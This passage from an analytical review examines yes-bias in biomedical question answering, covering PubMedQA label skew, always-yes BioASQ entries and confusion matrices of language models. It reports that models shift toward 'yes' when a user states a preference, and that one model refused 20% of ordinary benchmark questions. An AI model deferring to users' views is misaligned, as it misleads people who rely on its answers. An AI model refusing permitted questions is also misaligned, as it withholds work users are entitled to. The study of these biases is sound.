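Jin and colleagues report that "yes" is the most common label but do not explain why. In a sample of 200 items, 36.5% of the title questions were about whether some factor influences an outcome, 26% were about whether a treatment is good or necessary, 18% were about whether a factor is related to an outcome, and 18% were about whether a statement is true. Most titles therefore name an effect or a link that the researchers were looking for.

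Any further explanation for the "yes" answers is conjecture. Researchers usually test effects they have some reason to expect, and they may word the title so that "yes" is the expected result. Studies that find an effect may also be more likely to be published, in which case published titles would have a higher share of "yes" answers than all the questions researchers investigated. Some titles, such as "Sternal fracture in growing children: A rare and often overlooked fracture?", read like conclusions with a question mark added. PubMedQA can't separate these explanations because it contains only published papers. Trials that researchers registered before they knew the results would be better evidence.

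The labels in the automatic set depend on the grammar of each title, so the 92.8% labeled "yes" is not the share of studies with positive findings. A title stating that a drug "fails to reduce" pain has no negated verb, so the program would turn it into "Does the drug fail to reduce pain?" and label it "yes", although the drug did not work. Authors may also prefer a statement as a title when their finding is clear and a question when it is not. That would help explain why "yes" is so much less common among the question titles, but the paper doesn't test it.

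### BioASQ and its result tables

Biomedical experts write new questions each year for BioASQ, which began in 2012, instead of taking them from titles. Research teams enter systems to answer them. According to *Overview of BioASQ Tasks 13b and Synergy13 in CLEF2025* (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2025), the questions arrive in four batches, and teams have 24 hours to respond in each phase. In one phase the systems must find their own evidence, and in a later one, Phase B, they get articles and snippets that the experts selected. Some questions are yes/no, with no third option, and the others ask for a name, a list or a summary, so each batch has few yes/no questions. In 2025 the four batches had 17, 17, 22 and 26.

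The organisers publish a table of results for every batch, with accuracy, F1 for "yes", F1 for "no" and macro F1. Some entries have a dash instead of an F1 for "no". In the second batch of BioASQ's *Task 6b*, from 2018, 16 of the 18 entries with yes/no scores have the same results: accuracy 0.7692, F1 for "yes" 0.8696, a dash for "no", and macro F1 0.4348.

The table is enough to prove that these 16 entries always answered "yes". Every accuracy in the batch is a whole number of thirteenths, so it is easiest to count per 13 questions. The 16 entries each got 10 right and 3 wrong. The dash means that none of their correct answers was a "no", so any question whose correct answer is "no" must be among the 3 mistakes, and there can be at most 3 such questions.

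The organisers' baseline results show that there were also at least 3 no-items. The baseline got 5 questions right and 8 wrong, with an F1 for "no" of 0.4286. When a system answers every question, F1 for a class is twice its correct answers in that class, divided by that number plus all its mistakes. The baseline therefore got 3 no-items right, since 6/(6 + 8) = 0.4286. This means the batch had exactly 3 no-items and 10 yes-items, and the 16 entries got every yes-item right and every no-item wrong.

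Their F1 for "yes" shows that they did not leave the no-items blank. F1 is twice the number of correct "yes" answers divided by the sum of all "yes" answers and all yes-items. Here it is 0.8696, or 20/(13 + 10), so they answered "yes" to all 13 questions. The macro F1 of 0.4348 is half of 0.8696 because the dash counts as zero.

| Entry, per 13 questions | Yes-items right | No-items right | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
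|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 16 identical entries | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 | 76.9% | 0.43 |
| Entry based on OAQA | 7 of 10 | 2 of 3 | 69.2% | 0.64 |
| Organisers' baseline | 2 of 10 | 3 of 3 | 38.5% | 0.38 |

OAQA is an open-source system that did well in the early years of the contest. The entry based on it was the only one in this batch to do reasonably well on both kinds of question, but it would have ranked 17th by accuracy.

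A system can get a dash without always answering "yes". In the fifth batch of the same year, an entry called auth-qa-5 had a dash and an accuracy of only 45%. Fourteen other entries with a dash had 70%, so at least 70% of the questions were yes-items. This means auth-qa-5 missed every no-item and also yes-items that made up at least a quarter of the batch. The F1 for "yes" can't show whether a system always said "yes" either, because any system that answers every question without a single correct "no" has an F1 for "yes" of 2a/(1 + a), where a is its accuracy. Proving that a system always said "yes" requires another entry that got some no-items right.

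### Why the contest reports macro F1

BioASQ's *Task 2b*, from 2014, reports only accuracy for yes/no questions. Two entries in its first batch scored 0.9375. The table does not show whether they distinguished "yes" questions from "no" questions or answered "yes" to every question in a batch where 94% of the correct answers were "yes". The contest still scored yes/no questions by accuracy in 2016.

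*Overview of BioASQ 2026* (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2026) lists macro F1 as the official measure but doesn't give a reason. One reason may be its effect on rankings, since scoring the 2018 entries by macro F1 moves OAQA from 17th place to first. Macro F1 also keeps the always-yes score fairly steady from batch to batch. In the first batch of BioASQ's *Task 9b*, from 2021, several entries have an accuracy of 0.4815 and a macro F1 of 0.3250, which is what answering "yes" to everything scores when 13 of 27 items are yes-items. That accuracy is 29 points lower than the always-yes accuracy on the 2018 batch, but the macro F1 is only 11 points lower.

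### Perfect scores and always-yes entries side by side

Perfect yes/no scores are no longer unusual. Some entries in the first batch of BioASQ's *Task 10b* had them in 2022, and in the first batch of *Task 13b*, in 2025, 22 entries answered all 17 yes/no questions correctly. In the same 2025 batch, five entries answered "yes" to everything, with an accuracy of 70.6%, and five answered "no" to everything, with an accuracy of 29.4%, so the correct answer was "yes" for 12 questions and "no" for 5.

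The same reasoning gives the split for the other 2025 batches and for the first three batches of BioASQ's *Task 14b*, from 2026. The 2025 scores come from Phase B, and the 2026 scores come from systems that had to find their own evidence.

| Batch | Yes-items | No-items | Always-yes accuracy | Always-yes macro F1 | Best macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | 12 | 5 | 70.6% | 0.41 | 1.00 |
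| 2025, second | 10 | 7 | 58.8% | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| 2025, third | 15 | 7 | 68.2% | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 2025, fourth | 17 | 9 | 65.4% | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 2026, first | 10 | 7 | 58.8% | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 2026, second | 14 | 7 | 66.7% | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| 2026, third | 8 | 3 | 72.7% | 0.42 | 1.00 |

About two thirds of each year's questions have the answer "yes." In Phase B of the 2026 contest, where systems were given the experts' texts, the top macro F1 was 1.00 in all four batches, according to preliminary results from Nentidis and colleagues. Questions on topics where the evidence is still developing were harder. In a separate part of the contest devoted to them, the best scores in the last two rounds were 0.77 and 0.89.

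The always-yes entries of recent years are probably weak evidence of what language models believe. The five in the first batch of 2025, named bioinfo-0 to bioinfo-4, have the same pattern in every batch that year. They gave no answers to questions asking for a name or a list, yet the experts rated their full-paragraph answers about as highly as those of most other entries. In 2026, entries with the same names scored between 82% and 100% on yes/no questions. Most likely, the team entered "yes" as filler in 2025 because it was competing only on the paragraphs. The five always-no entries of the first batch scored between 82% and 94% in the second, which suggests a technical fault. A real yes bias would be harder to spot, since a model that has one still gets some no-items right and so has no dash.

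Perfect scores are weak evidence too, because the batches are so small. A system that wrongly says "yes" to one in five questions whose correct answer is "no" would still get all 5 such questions in the first 2025 batch right about a third of the time, and all 3 in the third 2026 batch about half the time.

The near-perfect entries are better evidence of whether errors lean toward "yes". In the first batch of 2025, 30 entries made exactly one mistake, and the two F1 values show which kind. Seventeen answered "yes" to a no-item and 13 answered "no" to a yes-item. If mistakes were equally likely on every question, only about 9 of the 30 would have been wrong "yes" answers. But all the entries answered the same 17 questions, and many came from the same teams, so a single difficult no-item could account for the whole excess.

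## What models' confusion matrices show on biomedical questions

The most direct claim of a yes bias on biomedical questions comes from the Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark. Moëll and colleagues had GPT-4 translate PubMedQA's 1,000 expert-labelled questions into Swedish, and people reviewed the translations. Each model had to answer only "ja", "nej" or "kanske" (yes, no or maybe). The researchers gave every model the same short prompts to avoid favouring the ones they had most practice prompting.

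The marking program removed spaces, put everything in lower case and accepted only an exact match, so a correct answer followed by an explanation counted as wrong. The researchers argue that any departure from the requested format could confuse medical staff in an emergency.

The benchmark also has three multiple-choice tests in Swedish: an exam for doctors, emergency cases and general-practice cases. A preference for "yes" can't help a model on these, so they are a useful comparison.

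| Responder | Translated PubMedQA | Doctors' exam | General-practice cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.8% | 71.4% | 71.0% |
| Always "yes" | 55.2% | – | – |
| GPT-4-turbo | 53.9% | 79.1% | 93.1% |
| Claude 3.5 (October) | 50.3% | 86.0% | 93.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 48.7% | 27.5% | – |
| o3 | 40.6% | 87.7% | 97.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.8% | 86.0% | 95.1% |
| GPT-4o | 27.9% | 83.2% | 88.9% |

Of the 16 models with scores on the translated PubMedQA, only Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3 70B did better than always answering "yes", by 16 and 8 questions out of 1,000. Gemma 7B, a small model from Google, did little better than random guessing on the five-option doctors' exam, yet it beat OpenAI's o3 on PubMedQA by eight points. Across the 14 models with scores on both tests, the correlation between the two is about −0.35. That could be chance with so few models, but the correlation should be clearly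 positive if PubMedQA tests medical knowledge. By comparison, scores on the doctors' exam have a correlation of 0.87 with scores on MMLU, a widely used English test of academic knowledge.

### The matrices of GPT-4-turbo and o3

Moëll and colleagues attribute the odd ranking to answer bias. Many models answered "yes" or "maybe" too readily, and favoring "yes" raises accuracy on a test where it is the most common correct answer. Newer models tended to spread their answers more widely and had a weaker yes bias, which lowered their accuracy. The researchers show the confusion matrices of GPT-4-turbo and o3 side by side, but give no cell counts in the text. In their conclusion, they put the "yes" preference at 34% without defining that figure.

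The invented recalls below illustrate how a lean could produce such a gap. With PubMedQA's mix of labels, they reproduce the accuracies of GPT-4-turbo and o3, though many other combinations would also fit.

| | Recall of "yes" | Recall of "no" | Recall of "maybe" | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning responder | 90% | 11% | 5% | 53.9% | 35% |
| Even responder | 40% | 41% | 42% | 40.6% | 41% |

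The responder that leans toward yes is 13 points more accurate, although it answers nearly nine in ten questions incorrectly when the correct answer is no. Someone asking it whether a useless treatment works would usually get the wrong answer.

The lean also affected the benchmark's overall ranking, because the PubMedQA questions make up 37.5% of the total score. GPT-4-turbo came first with 75.6%, even though o3 scored higher on all three other tests. Without PubMedQA, o3 would be first with 93.4% and GPT-4-turbo sixth with 88.6%. If o3 had answered "ja" to every PubMedQA question, its total would have risen from 73.6% to 79.1%, the best of any model. These figures support the view of Moëll and colleagues that PubMedQA is the least reliable part of their benchmark.

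The trend by age has exceptions. GPT-3.5, which is older than GPT-4-turbo, had the lowest score, 27.4%. The October version of Claude 3.5 scored 17 points higher than the July version.

### Why the Swedish scores were so low

A yes bias can't explain the lowest scores. A responder that knows nothing and answers only "yes" or "no" will score between 33.8%, from always saying "no", and 55.2%, from always saying "yes". GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and the July version of Claude 3.5 all scored below that range. A responder without knowledge can score that low only by often answering "maybe", which is correct for 11% of the questions, or by giving replies that the marking program rejects. To score as low as GPT-4o using only valid replies, it would have to answer "maybe" at least a quarter of the time.

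The models probably scored low mainly because they answered from memory, since the questions are too short to include the abstracts. Without the abstract, a model has to guess what one particular paper found, and general medical knowledge often isn't enough to tell. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on questions drawn from reviews of medical evidence rose from 60.3% to 91.6% when the researchers supplied the right abstract.

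Formatting probably matters less. Across the benchmark, the most common formatting error was leaving out an option's label, such as "a)". That error could hardly occur on PubMedQA, whose options apparently have no labels: they average 3.7 characters, the same as "ja", "nej" and "kanske" alone. Other errors were possible, since even "Ja." with a full stop would fail an exact match. But o3 scored 97% on the general-practice cases under the same rule, so it must have followed the format there almost every time. Formatting could explain more for the weaker models. Moëll and colleagues quote a long string of gibberish from Llama 3.1 70B, which scored highest on PubMedQA.

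Translation errors are harder to rule out as a cause of the low scores. The researchers mention them as a problem, and medical professionals have not reviewed every question. An eight-word title gives a model little context for working out what a mistranslated term meant. Still, the models handled Swedish well on the other tests, and translation errors would have to spoil a large share of the questions to bring o3 down to 40.6%. Asking the same models the English originals, also without abstracts, would show how much the translation lowered their scores.

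If missing abstracts are the main cause, the models that lean towards "yes" could be making a sensible guess about the base rate instead of showing a bias. "Maybe" is also a defensible reply from a model that hasn't seen the study, but it differs from the answer key 89% of the time.

### Yes, no and "no evidence" in Cochrane reviews

The published figures from the English study that tested GPT-4o-mini with and without abstracts let us reconstruct how often each model gave each answer. The study's questions come from 8,533 abstracts of reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical studies. GPT-4o turned each abstract into a question with the answer "yes", "no" or "no evidence". GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 then answered the questions without seeing the abstracts.

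The paper reports precision and recall for each answer. Multiplying recall by the number of items in a class gives the number of correct answers, and dividing that by precision gives the number of times the model gave that answer.

| | Correct labels | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "yes" | 61% | 67% | 55% |
| Share of "no" | 27% | 22% | 30% |
| Share of "no evidence" | 12% | 11% | 15% |
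| Recall of "yes" | – | 78% | 76% |
| Recall of "no" | – | 40% | 65% |
| Recall of "no evidence" | – | 17% | 37% |
| Accuracy | – | 60.3% | 67.8% |

GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was slightly below the 60.6% it would have scored by always answering yes. Its answers reflected some knowledge, since it got 40% of the no-items right, but its errors on the yes-items roughly cancelled what it gained elsewhere. GPT-5 performed about the same as GPT-4o-mini on the yes-items and far better on the rest.

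Treating "no" and "no evidence" as one class makes it possible to measure knowledge (d′) separately from a lean towards one answer (c). GPT-4o-mini answered "yes" to 49% of the items whose correct answer was not "yes", with d′ ≈ 0.80 and c ≈ −0.37, which indicates a lean towards "yes". GPT-5 did so for 22%, with d′ ≈ 1.47 and c ≈ 0.03, which indicates almost no lean.

Both models, even GPT-4o-mini with its lean towards "yes", said "yes" less readily than would have maximised their accuracy on this test. Because the correct answer was "yes" for 61% of the questions, the best criterion is about −0.54 for a responder with GPT-4o-mini's d′ and about −0.29 for one with GPT-5's. If GPT-4o-mini kept its actual criterion on a balanced set of questions, it would have a yes bias.

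These estimates depend on labels that GPT-4o wrote. The researchers checked 100 of the questions and found 86 fully consistent with the source and 6 partly correct. That accuracy is enough to support the large difference between the models in recall of "no", but wrong labels could account for small differences in the yes share.

The same paper reports a stronger case of affirmative errors on questions from guidelines written as ordinary prose. When the correct answer was "no", GPT-4o-mini got only 31.6% of these questions right. For example, it answered "yes" when asked whether dry needling adds any benefit to physical therapy for chronic neck pain, although the guideline stated that it "provides no added benefit". The paper attributes the errors to complicated negative wording in the guidelines. But its standard test gave the model only the question, and if this test did too, the model was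 not given that wording. A factual error about dry needling would explain the answer equally well.

### "Maybe" on PubMedQA with the abstract supplied

Models are much more accurate on PubMedQA when they are given the abstract, but "maybe" remains difficult. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.6% and a macro F1 of 0.570 on PubMedQA's 500 test items. If those items have the same mix of labels as the full 1,000, the correct answer is "maybe" for 55 of them, and the model got at most two of those right.

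The gap between the two scores shows this, as it does for the GPT-3.5 system on PubMedQA's leaderboard. The F1 values for "yes" and "no" must make up at least about 1.62 of the total of 1.71, which leaves too little for three correct "maybe" answers. Even these scores may be too high, because the researchers evaluated every version of the model on the same test items.

The researchers checked the model's calibration, meaning whether events that it gives a probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time. They found no miscalibration for "yes" or "maybe", but the probabilities for "no" were not extreme enough. The model may therefore give "maybe" a reasonable probability on many items and still almost never answer it. For example, if an item has probabilities of 45% for "yes", 25% for "no" and 30% for "maybe", the best single guess is "yes". If most maybe-items look like this one, a program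 that always records the most probable answer will miss nearly all of them. So a recall near zero for a rare answer is weak evidence of a bias against it.

Published results for the strongest recent models usually report only accuracy. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on all 1,000 questions, providing the abstract with each and asking for a direct answer without extended reasoning.

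| Model | Refused | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 20.0% | 65.0% | 81.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0% | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 71.7% | 71.7% |

Fable 5 ranks last if refusals count as wrong and first if they are left out. Neither ranking is a fair comparison, because the two Opus models and GPT-5 answered 200 questions that Fable 5 refused, and those questions may have been easier or harder than the rest. The refusals could also be spread unevenly across the labels. If Fable 5 mostly refused questions whose answer was "no", for example, its accuracy on the others would be little evidence of how it handles questions with that answer.

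Okonkwo and colleagues' results table does not break down accuracy by label, so readers cannot use it to check whether these models favor one answer. Opus 4.6 made 234 mistakes, but the correct answer is "maybe" for only 110 PubMedQA questions, so at least 124 mistakes were on questions whose correct answer was "yes" or "no". The model could have answered "yes" when the correct answer was "no", which would suggest a yes bias, or "maybe" when it was "yes", which would suggest excessive caution.

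*MedHELM PubMedQA*, a data set from the Stanford research group AIMS, records whether each of 13 models got each question right but not which answer the model gave, so it can't be used to calculate how often each model answered "yes". Anyone who matched the questions to PubMedQA's labels could still calculate each model's recall of "yes", "no" and "maybe", which would fill the diagonal of the confusion matrix. That would complete the matrix if there were only two possible answers, but with three, it could show that a model missed most of the questions whose correct answer is "no" without showing whether it had answered "yes" or "maybe".

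### When the evidence itself is uncertain

PubMedQA's "maybe" covers answers that depend on conditions. MedEvidence, the test introduced in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, was built to include a different kind of uncertainty, where the studies are too weak to support any answer. Three annotators turned the conclusions of 100 Cochrane reviews into 284 questions. Each asks whether an outcome, such as the risk of infection, is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another.

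The test allows five answers. "Higher" and "lower" mean the reviewers found a difference, even if they hedged it with "may". "No difference" means they reported no difference or no significant one. "Uncertain effect" means they analysed the data but considered the result too uncertain to support a conclusion. "Insufficient data" means no study had enough data for them to analyse.

The models were given the same studies the reviewers had used, in full where the licence allowed and otherwise as abstracts. They had to write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. Of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3 scored highest at 62.4%, followed by GPT-4.1 at 60.4%.

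MedEvidence can show whether models lean towards definite claims, but it can't measure a yes bias because none of its five answers is "yes". In the confusion matrix averaged over the models that were at least 40% accurate, models rarely answered "uncertain effect" and often confused it with "no difference". Recall was best for "higher" and "lower", somewhat worse for "no difference" and "insufficient data", and worst for "uncertain effect", on which every model did poorly. Llama 3.3 70B had the best recall of any model on "higher" and "lower" but did badly on "no difference" and "insufficient data", as a model would if it reported an effect whenever it was in doubt.

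One question asked whether daily COVID-19 testing of pupil and staff contacts led to more infections than sending them home to isolate. The only study found almost the same rate of symptomatic infection in both groups (ratio 0.96, 95% interval about 0.75 to 1.22). The reviewers chose "uncertain effect" because the interval was wide and staff test results were missing from many schools. None of the 24 models gave that answer. DeepSeek V3, for example, answered "no difference".

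DeepSeek V3 also made the opposite mistake. Two studies seemed to conflict on whether draining fluid after surgery prevented a type of cyst. The model answered "uncertain effect", but the reviewers had pooled the results and concluded that drainage made no difference. Again, none of the 24 models was right. An averaged matrix can therefore hide errors in both directions, even when a single model makes both kinds.

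Part of the confusion between "no" and "uncertain" may come from how each benchmark labels non-significant results. In a study of 87 premature infants, two in one group and none in the other developed necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease. The reviewers called the effect uncertain, and only DeepSeek V3 gave the same answer. Under PubMedQA's labelling rule, the answer would be "no" because the difference was not significant. A model that treats every non-significant result as "no" will do well on PubMedQA and badly on MedEvidence. Its errors on MedEvidence would then reflect this difference in labelling as much as overconfidence.

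The researchers put more weight on overconfidence. They wrote a second prompt that told models to grade the quality of each study before answering, but it did not consistently help, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20 points. They report that DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study, taken alone, agreed with the review's conclusion, but only 41% of the time when none did. This evidence is weaker than it appears because DeepSeek V3 also judged whether each study agreed. If it misread every study for a question, that question would count as one where the studies disagreed with the review.

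Newer models do not seem to avoid uncertain answers in every test. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) asked 750 questions about patients' health records, with four possible answers: "yes", "no" and two kinds of "indeterminate", apparently one for missing information and one for ambiguous information. Dividing a model's recall for an answer by its precision gives the ratio of how often the model gave that answer to how often it was the correct one. A ratio below 1 means the model gave the answer too rarely.

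| Model | Missing information | Ambiguous information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1.17 | 1.71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.37 | 0.63 |

Opus 5 used both indeterminate answers slightly too often, and often in the wrong cases. It was correct only 60% of the time when it reported missing information and 57% of the time when it reported ambiguity. The contrast with MedEvidence may be partly because models have improved since then, but the tasks also differ. Noticing that a record lacks a test result is probably easier than noticing that a published trial is too weak to trust.

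All ten named models had a higher F1 for "yes" than for "no" (0.81 against 0.77 for Opus 5, for example). This does not prove a yes bias, because F1 tends to be higher for a more common answer. Recall for "yes" and "no" would be better evidence, but the table gives precision and recall only for the indeterminate answers.

### True, false or neither

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) tested 16 fairly small open models (about 3 to 14 billion parameters). Its medical set contains true statements about which drugs treat which conditions, false ones such as "Zolpidem is indicated for the treatment of angina" (zolpidem is a sleeping pill), and statements about invented drugs and diseases, such as Alostat for "candigemia". Models chose a verdict from a multiple-choice prompt. For the invented items, the correct choice was "neither", because the drugs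 and diseases don't exist.

| Model | True statements called true | False statements called false | Invented items called neither | Invented items called false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 54% | 93% | 1% | 86% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 41% | 94% | 6% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 9B (base) | 70% | 51% | 24% | 19% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 47% | 9% | 97% | 0% |

At least eight of the 16 models recognised false medical statements more often than true ones, and at least four did the reverse. Llama and Qwen labelled nearly everything they didn't accept as false, including the invented drugs. Gemma leaned towards "true" and accepted 57% of the invented items. Mistral correctly answered "neither" for 97% of the invented items, but it also gave that answer for 85% of the false statements and 49% of the true ones.

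"False" differs slightly from "no" here because about half of the statements are negative. If a statement says that a drug is *not* indicated for some condition, calling it false means that the drug is indicated. The models that leaned towards "false" were therefore rejecting statements as worded, the opposite of agreeing with whatever they are given, rather than consistently denying that drugs work.

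Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also trained probes, which are separate classifiers that use a model's internal activity instead of its answers. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the best probe sorted the medical statements into the three classes with a Matthews correlation of 0.83. The model's own answers would score only about 0.4 if the test items have the same mix of labels as the full set. The probe had the advantage of training on labelled medical statements, so its score measures how much information a classifier can extract from the model. The confusion matrix of the model's answers still describes what a user would get.

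## Preferring the word "yes", agreeing, or choosing the first option

People also tend to agree with whatever a question asserts, which survey researchers call acquiescence. They detect it by asking about both a statement and its opposite. Across ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement, but only 42% disagreed with its opposite, although the two answers express the same view. Across seven studies, 22% agreed with both a statement and its opposite, while 10% disagreed with both. Braun cites an estimate of about 10% for the size of the effect.

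Acquiescence also affects factual questions. People answer yes/no questions correctly more often when the right answer is "yes". When they say they are guessing on true/false items, they choose "true" more often than "false".

Some psychologists attribute people's bias towards agreeing in surveys to an agreeable personality, and some sociologists attribute it to deference towards the interviewer. Lack of effort fits the evidence better. People usually look for reasons to agree first, and those who are tired or find the question hard may stop before they consider reasons to disagree.

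Language models don't get tired, but they could have learned the habit of agreeing from text that people wrote. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) tested models for acquiescence and four other survey biases. No model showed the human pattern on all five, and every model also reacted to changes in a question that don't affect people's answers. Braun points out that the acquiescence part used only 176 questions, with phrasings such as "wouldn't you say" that make it unclear whether "yes" means agreement.

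### Four sources of the same "yes"

Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether evening primrose oil helps eczema, and that it has no real knowledge of the matter. At least four tendencies could produce that answer:

- **Agreement with the assertion.** The model accepts any claim in a question. It would also accept the claim that the oil does nothing.
- **A pull to the word.** The model tends to write "yes", whatever "yes" means in that question.
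- **A pull to the position.** The prompt said "Answer yes or no", and the model picks the option printed first.
- **A pull to the affirmative verdict.** The model tends to answer in the affirmative even when the affirmative answer has another label, such as B.

These tendencies are distinct from sycophancy, which is deferring to the user's own view. A model can't defer to the user's view when it answers a PubMedQA title, because the title doesn't contain one.

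Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, measured sycophancy in 106 models with 20 personal decisions, such as whether to call a cat Luna or Willow. Each model judged both options, so a constant preference for "yes" or for one of the names cancelled out. Changing only the user's stated view, by writing "I've settled on Luna" before asking whether it was the better choice, raised "yes" answers by 24 percentage points on average, with increases in 105 of the 106 models.

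A habit of saying "yes" can easily look like sycophancy. Older models tended to say "yes" more often when the question ended in "right?", but much of that increase disappeared when Parikh replaced "yes" and "no" with letters. Newer models tended to say "yes" less often after "right?", and that decrease remained with letters.

The wording of a neutral question also affects how often models answer "yes". The models answered "yes" to 48% of questions like "Is Luna the better choice?" but to 71% of questions like "Should I go with Luna?" A yes share above half is not always a bias, because both names can be good enough, and a model can then answer "yes" to the second question about each name without contradicting itself.

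### Asking "do you agree?" and "do you disagree?"

A tester can separate agreement from the other tendencies by reversing the wording, as Dong and colleagues did for tool use, and asking both "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" about the same claim. The tester can then separate agreement from belief by asking a third question, about the opposite claim. The table assumes that the prompt always prints "yes" before "no".

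| What drives the answer | "Do you agree that the oil helps?" | "Do you disagree that the oil helps?" | "Do you agree that the oil does not help?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the oil helps | yes | no | no |
| Belief that it does not | no | yes | yes |
| Agreement with any assertion | yes | no | yes |
| Pull to the word "yes" | yes | yes | yes |
| Pull to the first option | yes | yes | yes |
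| Pull to the affirmative verdict | yes | yes | yes |
| Pull to the word "no" | no | no | no |

If a model treats the first two questions as opposites, it says "yes" to exactly one of them for each claim, so its share of "yes" answers over the pair is 50% whether the claims are true or false. A higher share means the model prefers the word "yes", the first option or agreeing, and further tests are needed to distinguish these three preferences.

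Braun used questions of this kind on nine tasks drawn from legal documents, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. The five models were two versions of Llama, one each of Mistral and Gemma, and GPT-4o. Each of about 7,600 questions had five phrasings. In one task, for example, the model saw a sentence and one of these questions:

- "What type of sentence is this?", with the answers "Definition" and "Other" (the neutral phrasing)
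- "Is the sentence defining a term?"
- "Do you agree that the sentence is defining a term?"
- "Don't you agree that the sentence is defining a term?"
- "Do you disagree that the sentence is defining a term?"

In English, the models chose "definition" less often when they could do so by saying "yes", the opposite of what we would expect if they acquiesced as people do. Compared with the neutral phrasing, the plain yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model, and "Do you agree?" raised it by 29% to 187%. Braun also reports more "no" answers under "Do you disagree?" for all but one model, and concludes that the models favour the word "no" whether it expresses agreement or disagreement.

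### What Braun's counts support

Readers can check that conclusion against the paper's counts. The first of the two neutral options was correct for 49% of the English questions, so an unbiased and accurate model would say "yes" to 49% of the plain and "agree" questions and to 51% of the "disagree" questions.

| Model | First option, neutral | "Yes", plain question | "Yes", "agree" | "Yes", "disagree" | "Yes", "agree" and "disagree" together |
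|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 59% | 67% | 59% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 38% | 42% | 78% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 71% | 75% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 37% | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 42% | 57% | 49% |

These figures support the claim that the models don't acquiesce. A model that accepted any assertion would choose the first option too often under both "agree" and "disagree", and none of the five does. The evidence for a bias towards "no" is much weaker. On the plain question, three models said "yes" less often than the facts warranted and two said it more often. Over the agree/disagree pair, four models leaned towards "yes" and GPT-4o was almost exactly balanced.

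Braun finds more "no" answers under the "disagree" phrasing because of the baseline used. Llama 3.1 8B said "no" 1,390 times under that phrasing, which is 190% more than the 479 times it chose the second option under the neutral phrasing. But saying "no" when asked whether you disagree corresponds to choosing the first option, which the model did 2,915 times under the neutral phrasing. Compared with that baseline, its "no" answers fell by about half.

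The "disagree" counts are somewhat ambiguous. The paper's text describes them as already inverted, which would turn the "yes" figures above into "no" figures and favour Braun's conclusion, but the results table labels them as "yes", and many of the single-task results fit that label better. On clauses about soliciting customers, GPT-4o gave the counted answer for 41 of the 42 clauses without a restriction and 3 of the 42 with one. Its answers were 95% correct if the counted answer was "yes, I disagree" and 95% wrong if it was "no", although GPT-4o classified the same clauses almost perfectly when asked directly.

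The neutral phrasing is also a poor baseline. Three models chose its first option for at least 80% of the questions, so any other phrasing was likely to produce fewer such answers. In one task, the models had to say whether a clause limits a party's liability, answering "Cap" or "Uncapped". Mistral answered "Cap" for all 1,246 clauses and was wrong on half of them. This task accounts for 72% to 86% of the drop in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral and Gemma. It accounts for the whole drop in Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o, which both chose the first option more often on the other English tasks when the question was yes/no.

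German and Polish showed no clear pattern. The plain yes/no question made three of five models answer "no" more often in German and four of five in Polish, but in both languages the shift toward "yes" or "no" often changed direction with the phrasing. Each language had only one task, so any difference between the languages could be due to the tasks.

Braun acknowledges that all the texts are legal and that each condition had only one prompt per task. Parikh adds that the questions always assert the first option. The prompts also always print "Yes" before "No", so the lean over the agree/disagree pair could reflect a preference for the word "yes", for the first option or for the affirmative verdict.

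### Crossing the verb, the order and the label

Huang designed a test that can distinguish between preferring the word "yes", agreeing, and choosing the first option. It uses 20 established moral dilemmas about subjects such as assisted dying and sacrificing one person to save others. In each, one course of action follows from weighing harms and benefits, and the other from keeping a moral rule. Huang ran 1.35 million trials on 23 configurations of ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The main results leave out two dilemmas about a vet, which some models refused to discuss.

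The first part of the test varies whether the question is "Do you approve?" or "Do you oppose?" and whether the instruction lists "yes" or "no" first. Every other word of the story and question stays the same. This separates a preference for the first option from a preference for "yes", but a preference for "yes" could still be for the word itself or for agreeing. The second part therefore replaces the words with letters and also varies which letter stands for "yes", which gives eight forms. The table lists the letter that each of four simple responders would choose.

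| Question | Instruction | Approves of the action | Prefers the letter A | Prefers what is printed first | Prefers the affirmative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve? | A for yes, B for no | A | A | A | A |
| Approve? | B for no, A for yes | A | A | B | A |
| Approve? | B for yes, A for no | B | A | B | B |
| Approve? | A for no, B for yes | B | A | A | B |
| Oppose? | A for yes, B for no | B | A | A | A |
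| Oppose? | B for no, A for yes | B | A | B | A |
| Oppose? | B for yes, A for no | A | A | B | B |
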